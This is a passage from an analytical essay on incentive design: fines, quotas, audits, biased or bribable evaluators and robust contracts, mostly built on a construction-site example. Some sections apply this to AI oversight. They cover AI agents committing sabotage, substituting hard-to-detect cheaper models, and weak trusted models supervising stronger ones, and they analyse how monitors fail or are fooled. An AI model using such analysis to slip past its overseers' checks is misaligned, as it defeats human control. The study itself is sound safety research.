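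Qazi divides the gain from each possible deviation by its detection gap and calls the largest result the deterrence ratio. For the ordinary shortcut, this ratio is 10/0.55, the smallest deterrent fine. Operators comply in all circumstances if and only if the deposit lost after a failed audit plus the discounted loss of future pay is at least the deterrence ratio. The result assumes that operators want to stay in the network and that honest conduct is the safest way to pass an audit.

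In Qazi's numerical example, the deterrence ratio is 20 and the deposit can be at most 10, so lower future pay has to supply the rest. Honest work costs the operator 10 a period, outside work would earn it 2, and an honest operator fails 5% of audits. Pay on probation has to be 13.5 to keep operators from leaving, and pay in good standing has to be 10.5 higher, or about 24. The network then pays an honest operator 23.5 on average, almost twice the 12 that would cover its work and forgone outside earnings. Raising the permitted deposit by 1 would save the network 0.85 a period for each operator.

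Long probation can weaken the threat, because an operator at the lowest level has little more to lose. If probation lasts five audits at the same low pay, an operator at the start of it loses only 66% as much by failing as it would if one pass restored full pay. Qazi finds that a single probation level is enough. Operators must also not be able to escape probation easily by leaving and rejoining under a new name.

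The framework is theoretical and assumes truthful audits. It is also designed to deter every profitable deviation. For the builder, this would require a penalty of 45.45, which would stop the useful shortcuts as well as the harmful ones. Qazi expects the greatest difficulty with services such as running AI models, where an operator can substitute a cheaper product that is hard to distinguish from the real one in an audit. As substitutes improve, the detection gap approaches zero and the deterrence ratio grows without limit.

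### A quota of exceptions

If the principal can count the shortcuts, it can also set a quota on how many the builder takes over a long period. The quota directly constrains the total but lets the builder choose when to take them. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein studied this way of linking many decisions in 2007.

In the running example, one period in ten is useful, so the principal could allow exactly 10 shortcuts in every 100 periods. A shortcut is worth 25 to the builder in a useful period and 10 in a harmful one, so a patient builder takes shortcuts in useful periods and uses any that are left near the end. The number of useful periods varies by chance. On average, the quota runs out too early to cover 1.2 useful periods per 100, and the builder uses 1.2 leftover shortcuts in harmful periods.

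| Policy | Joint gain per period compared with a ban |
|---|---|
| Smallest burned fine, α = 0.05 | 1.09 |
| 10 shortcuts in 100 periods | 2.29 |
| 100 shortcuts in 1,000 periods | 2.77 |
| Shortcuts in useful periods only | 3.00 |

The quota does better than the fine because it destroys no value and the principal never has to judge whether a particular shortcut was useful. However, the principal must count shortcuts accurately and block any beyond the limit. If the principal sees only flags, it can limit the number of flags over a long period, but this is a review like Radner's, with the same false alarms and need for patience.

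The principal also has to know roughly how often exceptions are justified. If a shortcut is justified in only one period in 20, the builder uses about half of a quota of 10 shortcuts per 100 periods on harmful ones, and the quota is no better than a ban. A quota, like a fine, also works well only if the builder wants the shortcut most when it does the least harm.

Good reasons for exceptions may also last for several periods. Escobar and Llanes (2015), in *Cooperation Dynamics in Repeated Games of Adverse Selection*, study patient players whose private circumstances persist from one period to the next. In the best equilibria, players sometimes act in ways that look uncooperative, and the others forgive them and take the act as a sign that their circumstances have changed. But the others also count these acts, and begin to punish when there are suspiciously many. A client who works this way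 would let the builder skip the drying time during a dry month without asking for proof, but would grow suspicious if he skipped it all year.

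## When the parties disagree about how often the monitor errs

So far we have assumed that the builder and the principal agree on the monitor's error rates. But a fine's deterrent effect depends only on what the agent expects to pay, so the incentive constraint has to hold at the agent's estimates of d and α. The true rates determine how much money the fine burns.

Suppose the builder thinks the detection gap is 0.40 when it is really 0.55. Under the minimum fine of 18.18, he expects the shortcut to cost him 7.27 in fines, which is less than the 10 he gains from it, so he takes it. A fine of 25 deters him, but at the true rates it wastes 2.63 a period instead of 1.91.

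| Gap the builder believes in | Smallest fine that deters him | Burned per period at the true rates | Lost per period under a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 18.18 | 1.91 | 3 |
| 0.45 | 22.22 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 0.40 | 25.00 | 2.63 | 3 |
| 0.35 | 28.57 | 3.00 | 3 |
| 0.30 | 33.33 | 3.50 | 3 |
| 0.20 | 50.00 | 5.25 | 3 |

If the believed gap may be below 0.35, a fine large enough to be safe destroys more value than the ban does. The last column never changes because a constraint that physically blocks the shortcut works whatever the builder believes. A builder who thinks the lock is weak may spend time trying to break it, but he still can't get in. But closing the site and relying on passers-by to report trespassers deters only a builder who expects them to report him.

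The builder may be right about the monitor. If he knows a way to hide shortcuts, so that d is 0.45, the fine of 25 burns 2.25 a period. If he knows that the monitor flags 20% of compliant periods, the gap is again 0.40, but the same fine burns 6.00 and the principal should have chosen the ban. If the fine doesn't deter an agent, the principal therefore needs to find out why the agent disagrees before raising it.

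The reason also affects wages. With a fine of 25, a builder who believes that α is 0.20 expects to pay 5 in each period he complies, and will want compensation for it. One who believes that d is 0.45 expects to pay 1.25.

### Agents who overrate the monitor

Overrating the monitor does no harm at the minimum fine of 18.18, or at any fine below 25. A useful shortcut gains the builder 25, so he takes it even if he thinks the monitor never errs. Above 25, a builder with too much faith in the monitor can give up useful shortcuts. At a fine of 28.57, he does so if he believes the gap is above 0.875. The fine then costs 4.43 a period, 3 in lost shortcuts and 1.43 in false alarms, which is worse than a ban.

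A principal whose builders disagree about the gap needs a fine that deters the builder with the lowest believed gap from ordinary shortcuts without deterring the builder with the highest from useful ones. The fine must be at least 10 divided by the lowest believed gap and less than 25 divided by the highest. Such a fine exists only if the highest believed gap is less than 2.5 times the lowest, where 2.5 is the ratio of the two gains. If beliefs range from 0.35 to 0.80, any fine from 28.57 to just under 31.25 works. If they range from 0.35 to 0.90, no single fine gets every builder to behave ideally.

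The principal can leave a few people undeterred. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) studies a similar choice for a firm that audits everyone at the same rate. The agents in its model differ in how much they lose when caught, not in what they believe. Audits deter those with the most to lose. When audits are costly, the best rate is usually too low to deter everyone, so some remaining cheating does not mean the audits have failed.

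This works for the builder only if the exceptions are very rare. At a fine of 25, an undeterred builder costs 42 a period, made up of 27 from harmful shortcuts and 15 in burned fines. If one builder in 200 believes the gap is only 0.20 and the others believe it is at least 0.40, a fine of 25 costs 2.82 a period on average, still better than the ban. A fine of 50 would deter the exception as well, but it would cost more than 5. Once such builders make up about 1%, the ban is better than the fine of 25.

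### Misjudged odds and the size of sanctions

Disagreement also weakens Becker's case for rare, large fines. Bebchuk and Kaplow (1992), in *Optimal Sanctions When Individuals Are Imperfectly Informed About the Probability of Apprehension*, doubt that most people know whether the chance of a ticket is 2.74% for double-parking and 0.89% for speeding. They assume people's estimates are right on average, with half guessing too high and half too low.

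In their example, an act does harm of 10. The state can impose a sanction of 500 with a probability of 2%, or one of 100 with a probability of 10%. Both have an expected value of 10, so people who know the odds behave the same under either. Now suppose half of the people overestimate the odds by one percentage point and the other half underestimate them by the same amount. Under the large sanction, the first group expects to pay 15 and the second 5. Under the small one, they expect to pay 11 and 9.

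The loss grows with the square of the error. Suppose people's gains from the act are spread evenly between 0 and 20. Those who expect to pay 15 forgo acts worth between 10 and 15 to them, which should go ahead. Those who expect to pay 5 commit acts worth between 5 and 10 to them, which should not. Either mistake causes an average loss of 0.625 per person. With the smaller sanction the loss is 0.025, so raising the probability from 2% to 10% is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.60 per person.

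The argument depends on how large people's errors are relative to the true probability. If they misjudged a probability of 2% by one percentage point and a probability of 10% by five, the relative error would be the same, and more enforcement would bring no improvement. Bebchuk and Kaplow think it plausible that relative errors are larger at very low probabilities, but call for research to check. A companion paper, *Optimal Sanctions When the Probability of Apprehension Varies Among Individuals*, reaches a similar conclusion when the true odds differ from person to person and the state cannot tell in advance who is hard to catch.

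The point is stronger for burned fines than for their sanctions, which cost nothing to impose. Suppose the principal inspects the builder in only half the periods, which lowers the true gap to 0.275, and the builder still underestimates it by 0.15. He now believes the gap is 0.125, so deterring him takes a fine of 80, which burns 4.20 a period, compared with 2.63 under full inspection. If he had instead underestimated the gap by the same proportion as before, the fine would have doubled to 50 and the burned amount would have stayed at 2.63.

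Random errors in builders' beliefs about the monitor also do not cancel out when every builder gains the same amount from a harmful shortcut. At the minimum fine, a builder who slightly underrates the monitor takes every such shortcut, while one who slightly overrates it behaves no better than a builder with correct beliefs.

### How experience changes the estimate

People's beliefs about their chance of arrest partly track actual arrest rates. Lochner (2007), in *Individual Perceptions of the Criminal Justice System*, used two data sets that followed people over time. People thought arrest was more likely where official arrest rates were higher, but their beliefs did not respond to information from random individuals or to neighbourhood conditions. Young men lowered their estimates after committing crimes without being arrested and raised them after being arrested. Lochner's estimates also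 suggest that a higher perceived risk of arrest significantly deters crime.

A builder who learns this way can stop complying after one or two misses. Suppose he knows α and estimates d at 0.6, as confidently as if he had seen the monitor flag three of five earlier shortcuts. The fine is 20. He takes a useful shortcut and the monitor misses it. His estimate falls to three in six, or 0.5, so he expects an ordinary shortcut to add 9 to his fines and gain him 10, and he takes it. The monitor misses the first useful shortcut 40% of the time. With a fine of 25, he would take an ordinary shortcut only after two misses in a row, which happens 16% of the time.

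A builder who underrates the monitor tends to correct his mistake, at a cost, because every further shortcut tests the monitor again. The opposite mistake can last much longer, because a builder who overrates the monitor so much that he never takes a shortcut never learns that one would probably have left him better off in a period when shortcuts were useful.

Learning does not help the principal if the monitor is poor. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) describes a model by Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou in which each undetected fraud lowers the monitor's perceived effectiveness, so frauds escalate. In that model, more intensive detection can even make matters worse, because people learn sooner that the monitor is ineffective.

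It is uncertain how much of this applies outside crime. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), on how the US tax authority should choose whom to audit, reports relatively little evidence on what taxpayers know about audit probabilities and mixed results from studies of whether audits deter. It also recommends some randomness in audits, since a group that knew it would never be audited might stop complying. A principal can try to correct pessimistic beliefs about its monitor by publishing the monitor's record, but Lochner's findings suggest that other people's experience may persuade the agent less than his own does.

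### Learning with a wrong model

More data will not correct an agent that considers only wrong models. *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs* (Li and Oikonomou, 2024) studies such an agent, which still updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. In the long run, the agent favours whichever model best fits the outcomes of its own actions, and those actions depend on the model it favours. A stable combination of model and actions is called a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

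The builder can serve as an example if every period is ordinary and the fine is 20. With the true rates, 0.6 and 0.05, he would expect a shortcut to add 11 to his fines, and would comply. But he considers only two models:

| Model | Flags after a shortcut | Flags after compliance | Added fine he expects from a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax monitor | 35% | 5% | 6 |
| Strict monitor | 80% | 15% | 13 |

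While he complies, he sees flags in 5% of periods, exactly as the lax model predicts, so he comes to believe that model and starts taking the shortcut. He then sees flags in 60% of periods, which fits the strict model slightly better, so he goes back to complying. He keeps switching indefinitely, and the share of periods in which he takes the shortcut settles at about 67%, where the two models fit equally well by the usual statistical measure. He would comply if he knew the true rates. A fine above 33.33 would deter him under either model.

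Li and Oikonomou prove that the frequency of each action settles down in this way when the agent has two actions, but give an example with three in which it never does. They also show that, however close one of the agent's models is required to be to the truth, there is a case in which the principal could have earned at least 1.81 times as much if the agent's beliefs had been correct. Most small errors need not reduce earnings this much, but a principal cannot assume that an agent whose beliefs are nearly correct will respond roughly as predicted.

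### Fining lies when both sides almost agree

If the principal and the agent both know a fact that no court can verify, they can try to get the truth from each other by fining lies. Suppose a finished wall is equally likely to be good, worth 20 to the client, or poor, worth 10. The client and the builder can both see which it is, but a court cannot. Under their contract, the client reports the wall's value and pays 18 if the report is good or 10 if it is poor. The builder can challenge a report that the wall is poor.

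After a challenge, the client pays a fine of 15 and may then buy the wall for 16. If the client buys, the builder receives both the price and the fine, 31 in total. If the client refuses, the builder must also pay a fine of 15, and both fines go to a third party.

The mechanism works perfectly if both parties know the wall's value. A client who lies about a good wall, worth 20, will still buy it for 16 after a challenge, so the builder profits from challenging and the lie costs the client 11. An honest client would refuse to pay 16 for a poor wall, so the builder does not challenge honest reports. As a result, neither party ever pays the large fines.

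Now suppose each party judges the wall separately and is right 99% of the time. If clients always reported honestly, a builder who saw a good wall but heard that it was poor would conclude that one of them had misjudged it. The client would refuse to pay 16, because two conflicting judgements make the wall worth 15 on average, so the builder wouldn't challenge. But if builders never challenge, clients have an incentive to lie. Universal honesty is therefore not an equilibrium, however small the chance of a misjudgement, because the builder treats an unexpected report as a lie only if an honest client could never have made it.

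In one equilibrium, clients who saw a good wall call it poor 2.4% of the time, and builders who disagree with a report of a poor wall challenge it 39% of the time. Lying remains rare, but clients who are challenged pay a fine that was supposed to be only a threat, and 46% of them are honest.

Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed in 2012 that arbitrarily small departures from shared knowledge can prevent such mechanisms from producing truthful reports and can also create equilibria with undesirable outcomes.

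Spite is another difficulty, and it arises even when both sides know the value. A client who has been challenged for lying gains 4 by buying the wall. Refusing costs the client that 4, but it costs the builder 46, who pays 15 instead of receiving 31. If more than 46% of challenged liars would refuse out of anger, the builder does better to accept the lie and take 10. Ernst Fehr, Michael Powell and Tom Wilkening reported in 2021 that large fines in mechanisms of this type led people to retaliate against legitimate challenges.

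### When each side sees its own signal

Repeated dealings complicate matters further, because the threat to end cooperation works best when both sides know it has been triggered. Suppose the client has to heat the site and the builder has to let the plaster dry. A sensor in the wall raises a flag with probability 0.05 if both do their part, 0.6 if one does not and 0.9 if neither does. Each party reads a separate copy of the sensor's report, and the copies agree 99% of the time. Each plans to stop doing its part for good after seeing a flag.

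When the builder first sees a flag, he is 99% sure that the client saw it too, so he stops. But suppose his next four readings are clear. A clear reading has a probability of 0.4 if the client is still heating the site and 0.1 if not, and the client's copies of those readings were probably clear as well. The builder now thinks there is a 71% chance that the client never saw the original flag and is still cooperating. He would rather resume cooperating than carry out a punishment that only he knows about, so he no longer wants to follow the plan, which was to punish for ever.

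George Mailath and Stephen Morris showed in 2002 that permanent punishment often fails in this way, even when the two sides' signals are arbitrarily close to identical. Plans that depend only on a fixed number of recent readings still work if the signals are close enough, because each side can then be fairly sure what the other has just seen. For example, if the builder and the client respond only to the latest reading, a single mismatched copy soon stops affecting what they do.

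A shared record that neither side can dispute removes the need to guess, as it does for payments between the parties after a flag. A lock also removes that need, because it works without anyone having to infer anything.

### Designing for the worst case

A principal that distrusts its own model can look for the scheme with the best guaranteed result. Gabriel Carroll solved this problem in 2015 for a principal that pays according to output and knows only some of the agent's possible actions. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (Peng and Tang, 2024) restates his result that the best guarantee among contracts without randomisation comes from a linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of output.

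Suppose the principal knows of one productive action, which costs the agent 25 and yields 100 on average. If the agent's share is one half, this action gives him 50 − 25 = 25. He will choose an unknown action only if it gives him at least as much. Since his pay is half of output, such an action must yield at least 50, and the principal keeps at least 25. A share of 0.3 would guarantee the principal only 11.67, because the agent would gain only 5 from the known action and might switch to a much less productive one. For a known action with output y and cost c, the best share is √(c/y) and the guarantee is (√y − √c)².

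Choosing the share at random does better. Peng and Tang work out the best distribution, which in this example ranges from 0 to about 0.62 and raises the guaranteed average from 25 to 38.2. The agent sees the share before he acts, but the set of actions open to him must not depend on the share drawn, because randomising would gain nothing if it could.

The guarantee also assumes that no action has negative expected output. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), objects that this excludes acts such as corporate sabotage, which could severely harm the principal and should not be ruled out when the agent is an AI system. The objection is decisive when the agent has limited liability, meaning that his pay cannot fall below zero. Suppose an unknown, effortless action yields 60 with probability 0.9 and a loss of 10,000 otherwise. An agent with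 a share of one half expects 27 from this action and prefers it to the known one, while the principal expects to lose 973. If the agent had to bear half the loss, he would not choose it.

A direct constraint that removes the catastrophic act restores the guarantee, much as the quota protected the regulator from an overoptimistic developer. The linear contract then has to handle only unknown acts that are lazy or wasteful. According to AISI, how best to balance reducing the chance of harm with keeping the agent useful is an open problem.

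A different worst case is an agent whose possible actions are known but who chooses one slightly worse for himself than the best. In *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues, 2025), the agent may take any action that leaves him less than δ worse off than his best one, and the principal prepares for the one it would like least. The paper lists several possible reasons for such choices, including that the agent misreads the contract or the principal misjudges the agent.

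The principal can protect itself by giving the agent a share λ of whatever profit the original contract left it. A mistake that costs the agent less than δ can then reduce that profit by at most δ/λ, because the agent bears part of the loss. If the original contract would earn the principal V with an agent who never errs, and all amounts lie between 0 and 1, the principal keeps at least

(1 − λ)(V − δ/λ).

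With λ = √δ, this guarantee is at least V − 2√δ + δ. For V = 0.7 and δ = 0.01, the guarantee itself is 0.54, so preparing for mistakes this small costs the principal at most 23% of its profit. Bacchiocchi and colleagues show that in some cases with many possible actions, the principal can keep little more than V − 2√δ + δ.

The precaution costs less with the builder because he has only two actions. If he might take a shortcut even when it leaves him up to 2 worse off, the fine has to be 12/0.55, or 21.82, and it wastes 2.29 a period. The fine remains better than the ban until the loss he might accept reaches 5.71.

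Misjudged odds are harder to allow for than this kind of carelessness, because the required allowance grows with the fine. A builder who underestimates the gap by 0.15 underestimates the expected cost of a shortcut by 2.73 at the minimum fine. Adding 2.73 to the gain in the formula raises the fine to 23.14, but at that fine he underestimates the cost by 3.47, so he still takes the shortcut. The allowance equals his underestimate only at a fine of 25.

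## Evaluators that are noisy, biased or self-interested

The monitor in the running example has fixed error rates and no interests of its own. In practice, flags come from an evaluator, such as an inspector, a test or a colleague. The principal can sometimes make up for the evaluator's mistakes by using a second one.

Suppose the principal has two evaluators, each with d = 0.6 and α = 0.05, whose errors are independent. If it fines the builder only when both flag him, he pays with probability 0.36 after a shortcut and 0.0025 after complying. The smallest deterrent fine rises from 18.18 with one evaluator to 27.97, but the amount it burns per period falls from 1.91 to 1.07. If the principal fines him when either evaluator flags him, the probabilities are 0.84 and 0.0975. The smallest deterrent fine is then 13.47, and it burns 2.31 per period.

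Requiring two flags is therefore better if the principal can impose large fines, while acting on either flag is useful if it can't. If a builder has only 15 to lose, the principal can't deter it with any threshold on a single evaluator's score, but can with a fine of 13.47 imposed when either evaluator raises a flag. Fining the builder 9.09 for each flag separately would gain nothing, because it wastes the same 1.91 as using a single evaluator.

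If a fine requires two flags, the second evaluator needs to check only after the first has raised one, which happens in 10.5% of periods. The saving of 0.84 per period therefore justifies a second check that costs up to 8.

All this depends on the errors being independent. The next table shows what happens when the two evaluators always make certain errors together.

| Errors the evaluators share | Fine if both must flag | Burned per period | Fine if either flag is enough | Burned per period |
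|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.97 | 1.07 | 13.47 | 2.31 |
| False alarms | 32.26 | 2.61 | 12.66 | 1.63 |
| Misses | 16.74 | 1.04 | 19.90 | 2.94 |
| False alarms and misses | 18.18 | 1.91 | 18.18 | 1.91 |

If damp weather makes properly dried plaster look wet to both evaluators, requiring two flags doesn't protect a compliant builder. It also lets off builders whom one evaluator catches and the other misses, so it does worse than a single evaluator. Evaluators who share every error are no better than one. To choose the right rule, the principal needs to know which errors the evaluators share, as well as each evaluator's error rates.

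### Lenient and harsh evaluators

Leniency is easy to correct if it is random. An evaluator that ignores half of its flags at random has the same effect as one that looks in only half of the periods, so doubling the fine restores deterrence with no extra loss. Harshness is more harmful. If an evaluator adds a flag in 5% of the periods in which it found nothing, α rises to 0.0975, and the loss from the fine needed is 2.87, almost as much as the loss from the ban.

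A harsh evaluator can also cause the deviations it suspects. Suppose the fine is 18.18 and the evaluator wrongly flags builders from one town in 20% of compliant periods. A shortcut then adds only 7.27 to their expected fines, so they take it every time, and their records appear to justify the evaluator's suspicion. MacLeod (2003), in *Optimal contracting with subjective evaluation*, similarly argues that discrimination lowers a person's performance as well as their pay, so a study that compares people with equal performance may underestimate the discrimination.

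### When the judge keeps the fine

An evaluator's opinion is often private, and a principal that judges the plaster and keeps the fine would always claim to be dissatisfied. To remove this temptation, the principal has to pay out the same amount whatever it reports. It could set aside 30 for each wall and, if satisfied, give it all to the builder. If dissatisfied, it would give 11.82 to the builder and 18.18 to a charity. Fuchs (2005), in *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations*, mentions baseball clubs that fine their players and give the money away.

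Burning money after every slightly disappointing evaluation would be wasteful. MacLeod finds that pay varies less with performance when evaluations are subjective than when outsiders can verify them. In simple versions of the model, everyone receives the same pay except those who get the worst evaluation.

The principal could reduce the waste by selling the right to collect the fines. A risk-neutral buyer would pay about 1.91 a period in advance, so the fines would be transferred rather than burned. But the buyer would then gain from every flag and might bribe the principal to report more of them. If the principal employs two builders, each one's fines can go to the other, which also leaves the principal's total payment unchanged. Fuchs similarly finds that tournaments between agents can provide incentives without burning money.

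With one agent, the principal can burn less money by judging several periods together. Fuchs shows that with a fixed number of periods and no limit on the fine, the best contract burns money only if every outcome was bad. The expected cost is then the same for any number of periods. In ordinary periods of the running example, it is 0.91 for the whole relationship, whereas separate fines would cost 0.91 per period. Each added period makes the required penalty 20 times larger, as with the threat to end the relationship only after several flags in a row.

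The builder must again not learn how he is doing in the meantime, but he may infer it from his own impressions. Chan and Zheng (2009) find that the loss from punishment increases with the correlation between the principal's evaluation and the agent's own. They would let an agent make up for early failures with later successes, and would give a larger reward to an agent who improves than to one who gets worse.

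When the relationship has no fixed end, the principal can destroy value by ending it. Fuchs proves that any contract is equivalent to one in which the agent gets a constant wage, no bonuses and no feedback until he is fired.

*Stochastic contracts and subjective evaluations* (Lang, 2023) describes another weakness of payments to outsiders. Once the principal has reported a bad wall, both it and the builder would rather share the 18.18 than give it to charity. If they split it equally, the principal gains 9.09 from every report of a bad wall, which gives it a reason to lie, and the builder loses only 9.09, which is too little to deter bad work.

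Lang's solution is to randomize the agent's pay after a bad evaluation. Suppose a risk-averse builder normally receives 100, but after a bad report a coin toss decides whether he gets 22.86 or 177.14. The principal pays 100 on average either way, so it has no reason to lie. If the builder's utility is the square root of his pay, the gamble is as bad for him as a certain loss of 18.18. The toss should follow the report immediately, because once the coin has landed, whichever side won will refuse to renegotiate. The method doesn't work on a risk-neutral agent, and a risk-averse one still suffers when a bad report is mistaken.

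### Bribes, threats and auditors chosen by the firm

An inspector whom the principal pays a fixed wage gains nothing from a false flag but may accept a bribe to hide a true one. The builder would pay up to 18.18 to avoid a fine of that size. If the going bribe is 5, taking a shortcut adds only 2.75 on average to what he pays in bribes, so he takes it. Jean Tirole analysed collusion between a supervisor and an agent in 1986.

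The principal can outbid the builder's bribe by paying the inspector 18.18 from the fine for each flag. This works if the inspector can hide evidence but not invent it, as with a dated photograph of somebody painting wet plaster. If the inspector's word is the only evidence, the same reward leads it to flag the builder in every period. Because rewarding flags prevents bribery but encourages fabrication, the principal has to know which of the two the evidence rules out before choosing how to pay an inspector.

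Locks have a similar problem if somebody holds the key. A corrupt keyholder would charge the builder just under 10 to open the lock, because that price brings in nearly 10 a period, while a price of 25 brings in only 2.5 on average. At the lower price, the builder takes every shortcut. A price between 10 and 25 would let through only the useful shortcuts, which is the ideal outcome.

An agent may also threaten the evaluator. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies a principal who uses a monitor's reports to decide when to intervene against an agent. If the principal intervened only after a report, every intervention would show the agent that the monitor had reported. Responding strongly to reports deters best when monitors are always truthful, but it also makes retaliation against them easier. Suppose the principal intervenes after half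 of all reports, and also in 10% of periods without one. If the monitor reports in half of all periods, an intervention implies an 83% chance that the monitor reported, rather than certainty.

Firms in many regulated markets choose and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a reform of this arrangement in a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India. Under the existing system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard, although true emissions were typically higher. The reform changed the audit market to give auditors an incentive to report accurately.

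The auditors in the reformed market reported more truthfully, and a much smaller share of plants falsely passed as compliant. The auditors had evidently been able to measure pollution all along, since a change in incentives was enough to improve their reports. The plants responded by cutting their emissions, as the incentive constraint predicts. If auditors pass every plant, the detection gap is zero, and no fine based on their reports can deter pollution.

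### Checking the checker

Even an honest inspector is tempted to stop looking once the builder complies. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) proposes a contract that makes the monitor responsible for monitoring. It can work even when monitoring takes effort and only the monitor sees the results, and Rahman shows under what conditions it does.

The principal can motivate the inspector to look by secretly creating some deviations. Suppose a look costs the inspector 2. In 2% of periods, chosen at random, the principal secretly tells the builder to take the shortcut and exempts him from the fine. The inspector earns a bonus of 181.80 for flagging one of these planted shortcuts and pays 3.71 for flagging a builder who had orders to comply. An inspector who doesn't look breaks even on average, whether flagging everything or nothing. One who looks and reports honestly earns 2 on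 average, which just covers the cost of looking, so a slightly larger bonus makes looking worthwhile.

The planted shortcuts are themselves harmful. Each causes a joint loss of 30, which averages 0.60 a period. Planting them in only 0.2% of periods would cut this average to 0.06, but the bonus would have to be ten times as large. The principal can get as close as it likes to full compliance this way but can't reach it, because an inspector who knew there was nothing to find would stop looking. The scheme has the same appeal as Becker's rare, large fines and needs similar commitment. It fails if the builder tells the inspector which shortcuts are planted, since the inspector can then collect the bonuses without looking.

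Evaluators can also check one another. But if the principal pays two evaluators for agreeing, both may stop working, because neither gains by investigating if the other is guessing. In *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026) look for contracts that rule out this outcome in a team whose members work on related tasks, so that each member's findings help to evaluate the others. In the cheapest such contract, the principal checks the member whose task is closest to its own expertise. That member's reports are then credible enough for the principal to use them to check the next member, and so on down a chain.

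For example, suppose that neighbouring tasks have the same yes-or-no answer 90% of the time, a guess matches half the time, and finding the answer costs 2. A bonus of 2/(0.9 − 0.5) = 5 for matching the member above makes working worthwhile. Each member then earns 4.5 on average, so the principal pays three members 13.5 in total. If the principal compared all three with its own answer, the two more distant members would match only 82% and 75.6% of the time, and the total would rise to 15.5.

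In such a chain, the principal doesn't base members' pay on reports from those below them, even though those reports contain useful information. The contract also favours tasks close to what the principal already knows, because they are cheaper to check. Ichihashi and colleagues show that secrecy can almost remove this distortion. The principal occasionally gives two members closely related tasks and promises them large bonuses, without telling them that the tasks overlap. Everyone then has a reason to work, while most tasks remain spread out.

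### A supervisor who knows the agent but not the work

An evaluator may know the agent well and still be unable to judge the work. Bergemann and colleagues study this case for AI systems, where a weak but trusted model might read a stronger one's reasoning and detect its bias. Their example has the same mathematics as the foreman's repairs, in which the right amount to spend is θ, the foreman wants to spend θ + b, and losses are squared errors. A supervisor sees b but never θ, and prefers spending of θ + w, where w is its own bias.

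The supervisor acts before the foreman learns θ, and the principal decides which instrument it may use:

- With approval, the supervisor either lets the foreman spend what he likes or orders him to spend 0.5.
- With permitted amounts, it chooses any set of amounts and the foreman picks from the set.
- With rewards, it attaches a reward to every amount, and the foreman takes this into account.

Rewards give the supervisor complete control over the foreman's spending. A reward of −2(b − w)a for spending a replaces the foreman's bias b with the supervisor's bias w, so the foreman spends exactly θ + w and the principal loses w².

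Suppose w is 0.1 and the foreman's bias is either 0 or 0.3. The principal's average losses are as follows.

| Supervisor's instrument | Foreman with no bias | Foreman with a bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0 | 0.090 |
| Permitted amounts | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

With approval, the supervisor lets even the biased foreman spend freely, because a fixed 0.5 would be worse for the supervisor. When it can set permitted amounts, the supervisor caps the biased foreman at 0.9, looser than the 0.7 the principal would choose, and makes the unbiased foreman spend at least 0.2. Each wider set of instruments helps the supervisor, but the principal gains only if better control of a biased foreman outweighs the harm the supervisor's bias does when the foreman is unbiased.

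With these numbers, approval is the best of the three for the principal if fewer than 9.1% of foremen are biased. Permitted amounts are best between 9.1% and 12.1%, and rewards are best above 12.1%. If the share of biased foremen is instead held at 5% and the supervisor's bias varies, rewards are best up to a bias of about 0.058, permitted amounts between about 0.058 and 0.083, and approval above about 0.083.

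The principal could also ignore the supervisor and set one cap for every foreman, using the formula for an unknown bias. When w is 0.1, this cap beats approval and permitted amounts whenever some foremen are biased. It also beats rewards unless more than about 15% of foremen are biased. Relying on a supervisor with special knowledge of the foreman can therefore be worse than using a cap that ignores that knowledge.

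### A menu that makes the supervisor honest

Bergemann and colleagues show that the principal can do better by restricting the rewards the supervisor may choose. The supervisor reports the foreman's bias as b̂, and this report determines the foreman's rewards. For spending a between 0 and 1, the reward is −2b̂a, which cancels a bias of b̂. If the report is true, the foreman spends θ and the principal loses nothing.

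A supervisor with a bias of 0.1 would like to report 0.2 for a foreman whose bias is 0.3. The foreman would then overspend by 0.1, which is what the supervisor wants. To prevent this, the menu also permits two absurd amounts, ā and 1 − ā, and forbids everything else outside the range from 0 to 1. If the supervisor's bias is at most 0.1 in either direction, ā can be 1.6, so the other extreme is −0.6. Their rewards are

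0.36 − 3.2b̂ for spending 1.6, and 0.36 + 1.2b̂ for spending −0.6.

These rewards are set so that an honest report never leads the foreman to an extreme, but a false one sometimes does. After a report of 0.2, the foreman acts as if he had a bias of 0.1. On a repair that needs 0.95, he would like to spend 1.05, but the menu forbids it and he prefers 1.6 to 1, so he spends 1.6. He does the same on every repair that needs more than 0.9. The supervisor gets its ideal spending on the other repairs, but its average loss is 0.030, compared with 0.010 if it tells the truth. Similarly, if the supervisor exaggerates the bias, the foreman spends −0.6 on the cheapest repairs.

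The principal doesn't need to know the supervisor's bias, only a limit on its size. Bergemann and colleagues prove that every supervisor within the limit strictly prefers to tell the truth. The proof relies on several other assumptions:

- The supervisor sees the foreman's bias exactly, and the foreman sees θ exactly.
- Both have squared losses, so an absurd amount hurts the supervisor much more than its usual disagreement with the principal.
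- Rewards cost the principal nothing and can take any size, which is more natural for training an AI system than for paying a foreman.
- The extreme amounts are physically possible, and the principal really will let the foreman choose them.

Small failures of these assumptions can raise the principal's loss considerably. Suppose the supervisor honestly misreads the foreman's bias by 0.05. Under the menu, the foreman then goes to an extreme on one repair in twenty, and the principal's average loss is 0.022. If the supervisor could choose rewards freely, the same error would raise the average loss only from 0.010 to 0.0125. If the supervisor's own bias is 0.3 but the principal allowed for only 0.1, the supervisor understates a foreman's bias of 0.3 by about 0.17. The principal then loses 0.107, more than the 0.083 from ordering 0.5 every time.

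The menu keeps the supervisor honest by leaving available the acts that a cautious principal would most want to remove, whereas a direct constraint would remove them. Leaving them available is reasonable if the worst act is a wasteful repair, but not if it is a catastrophe.

### What no evaluator can see

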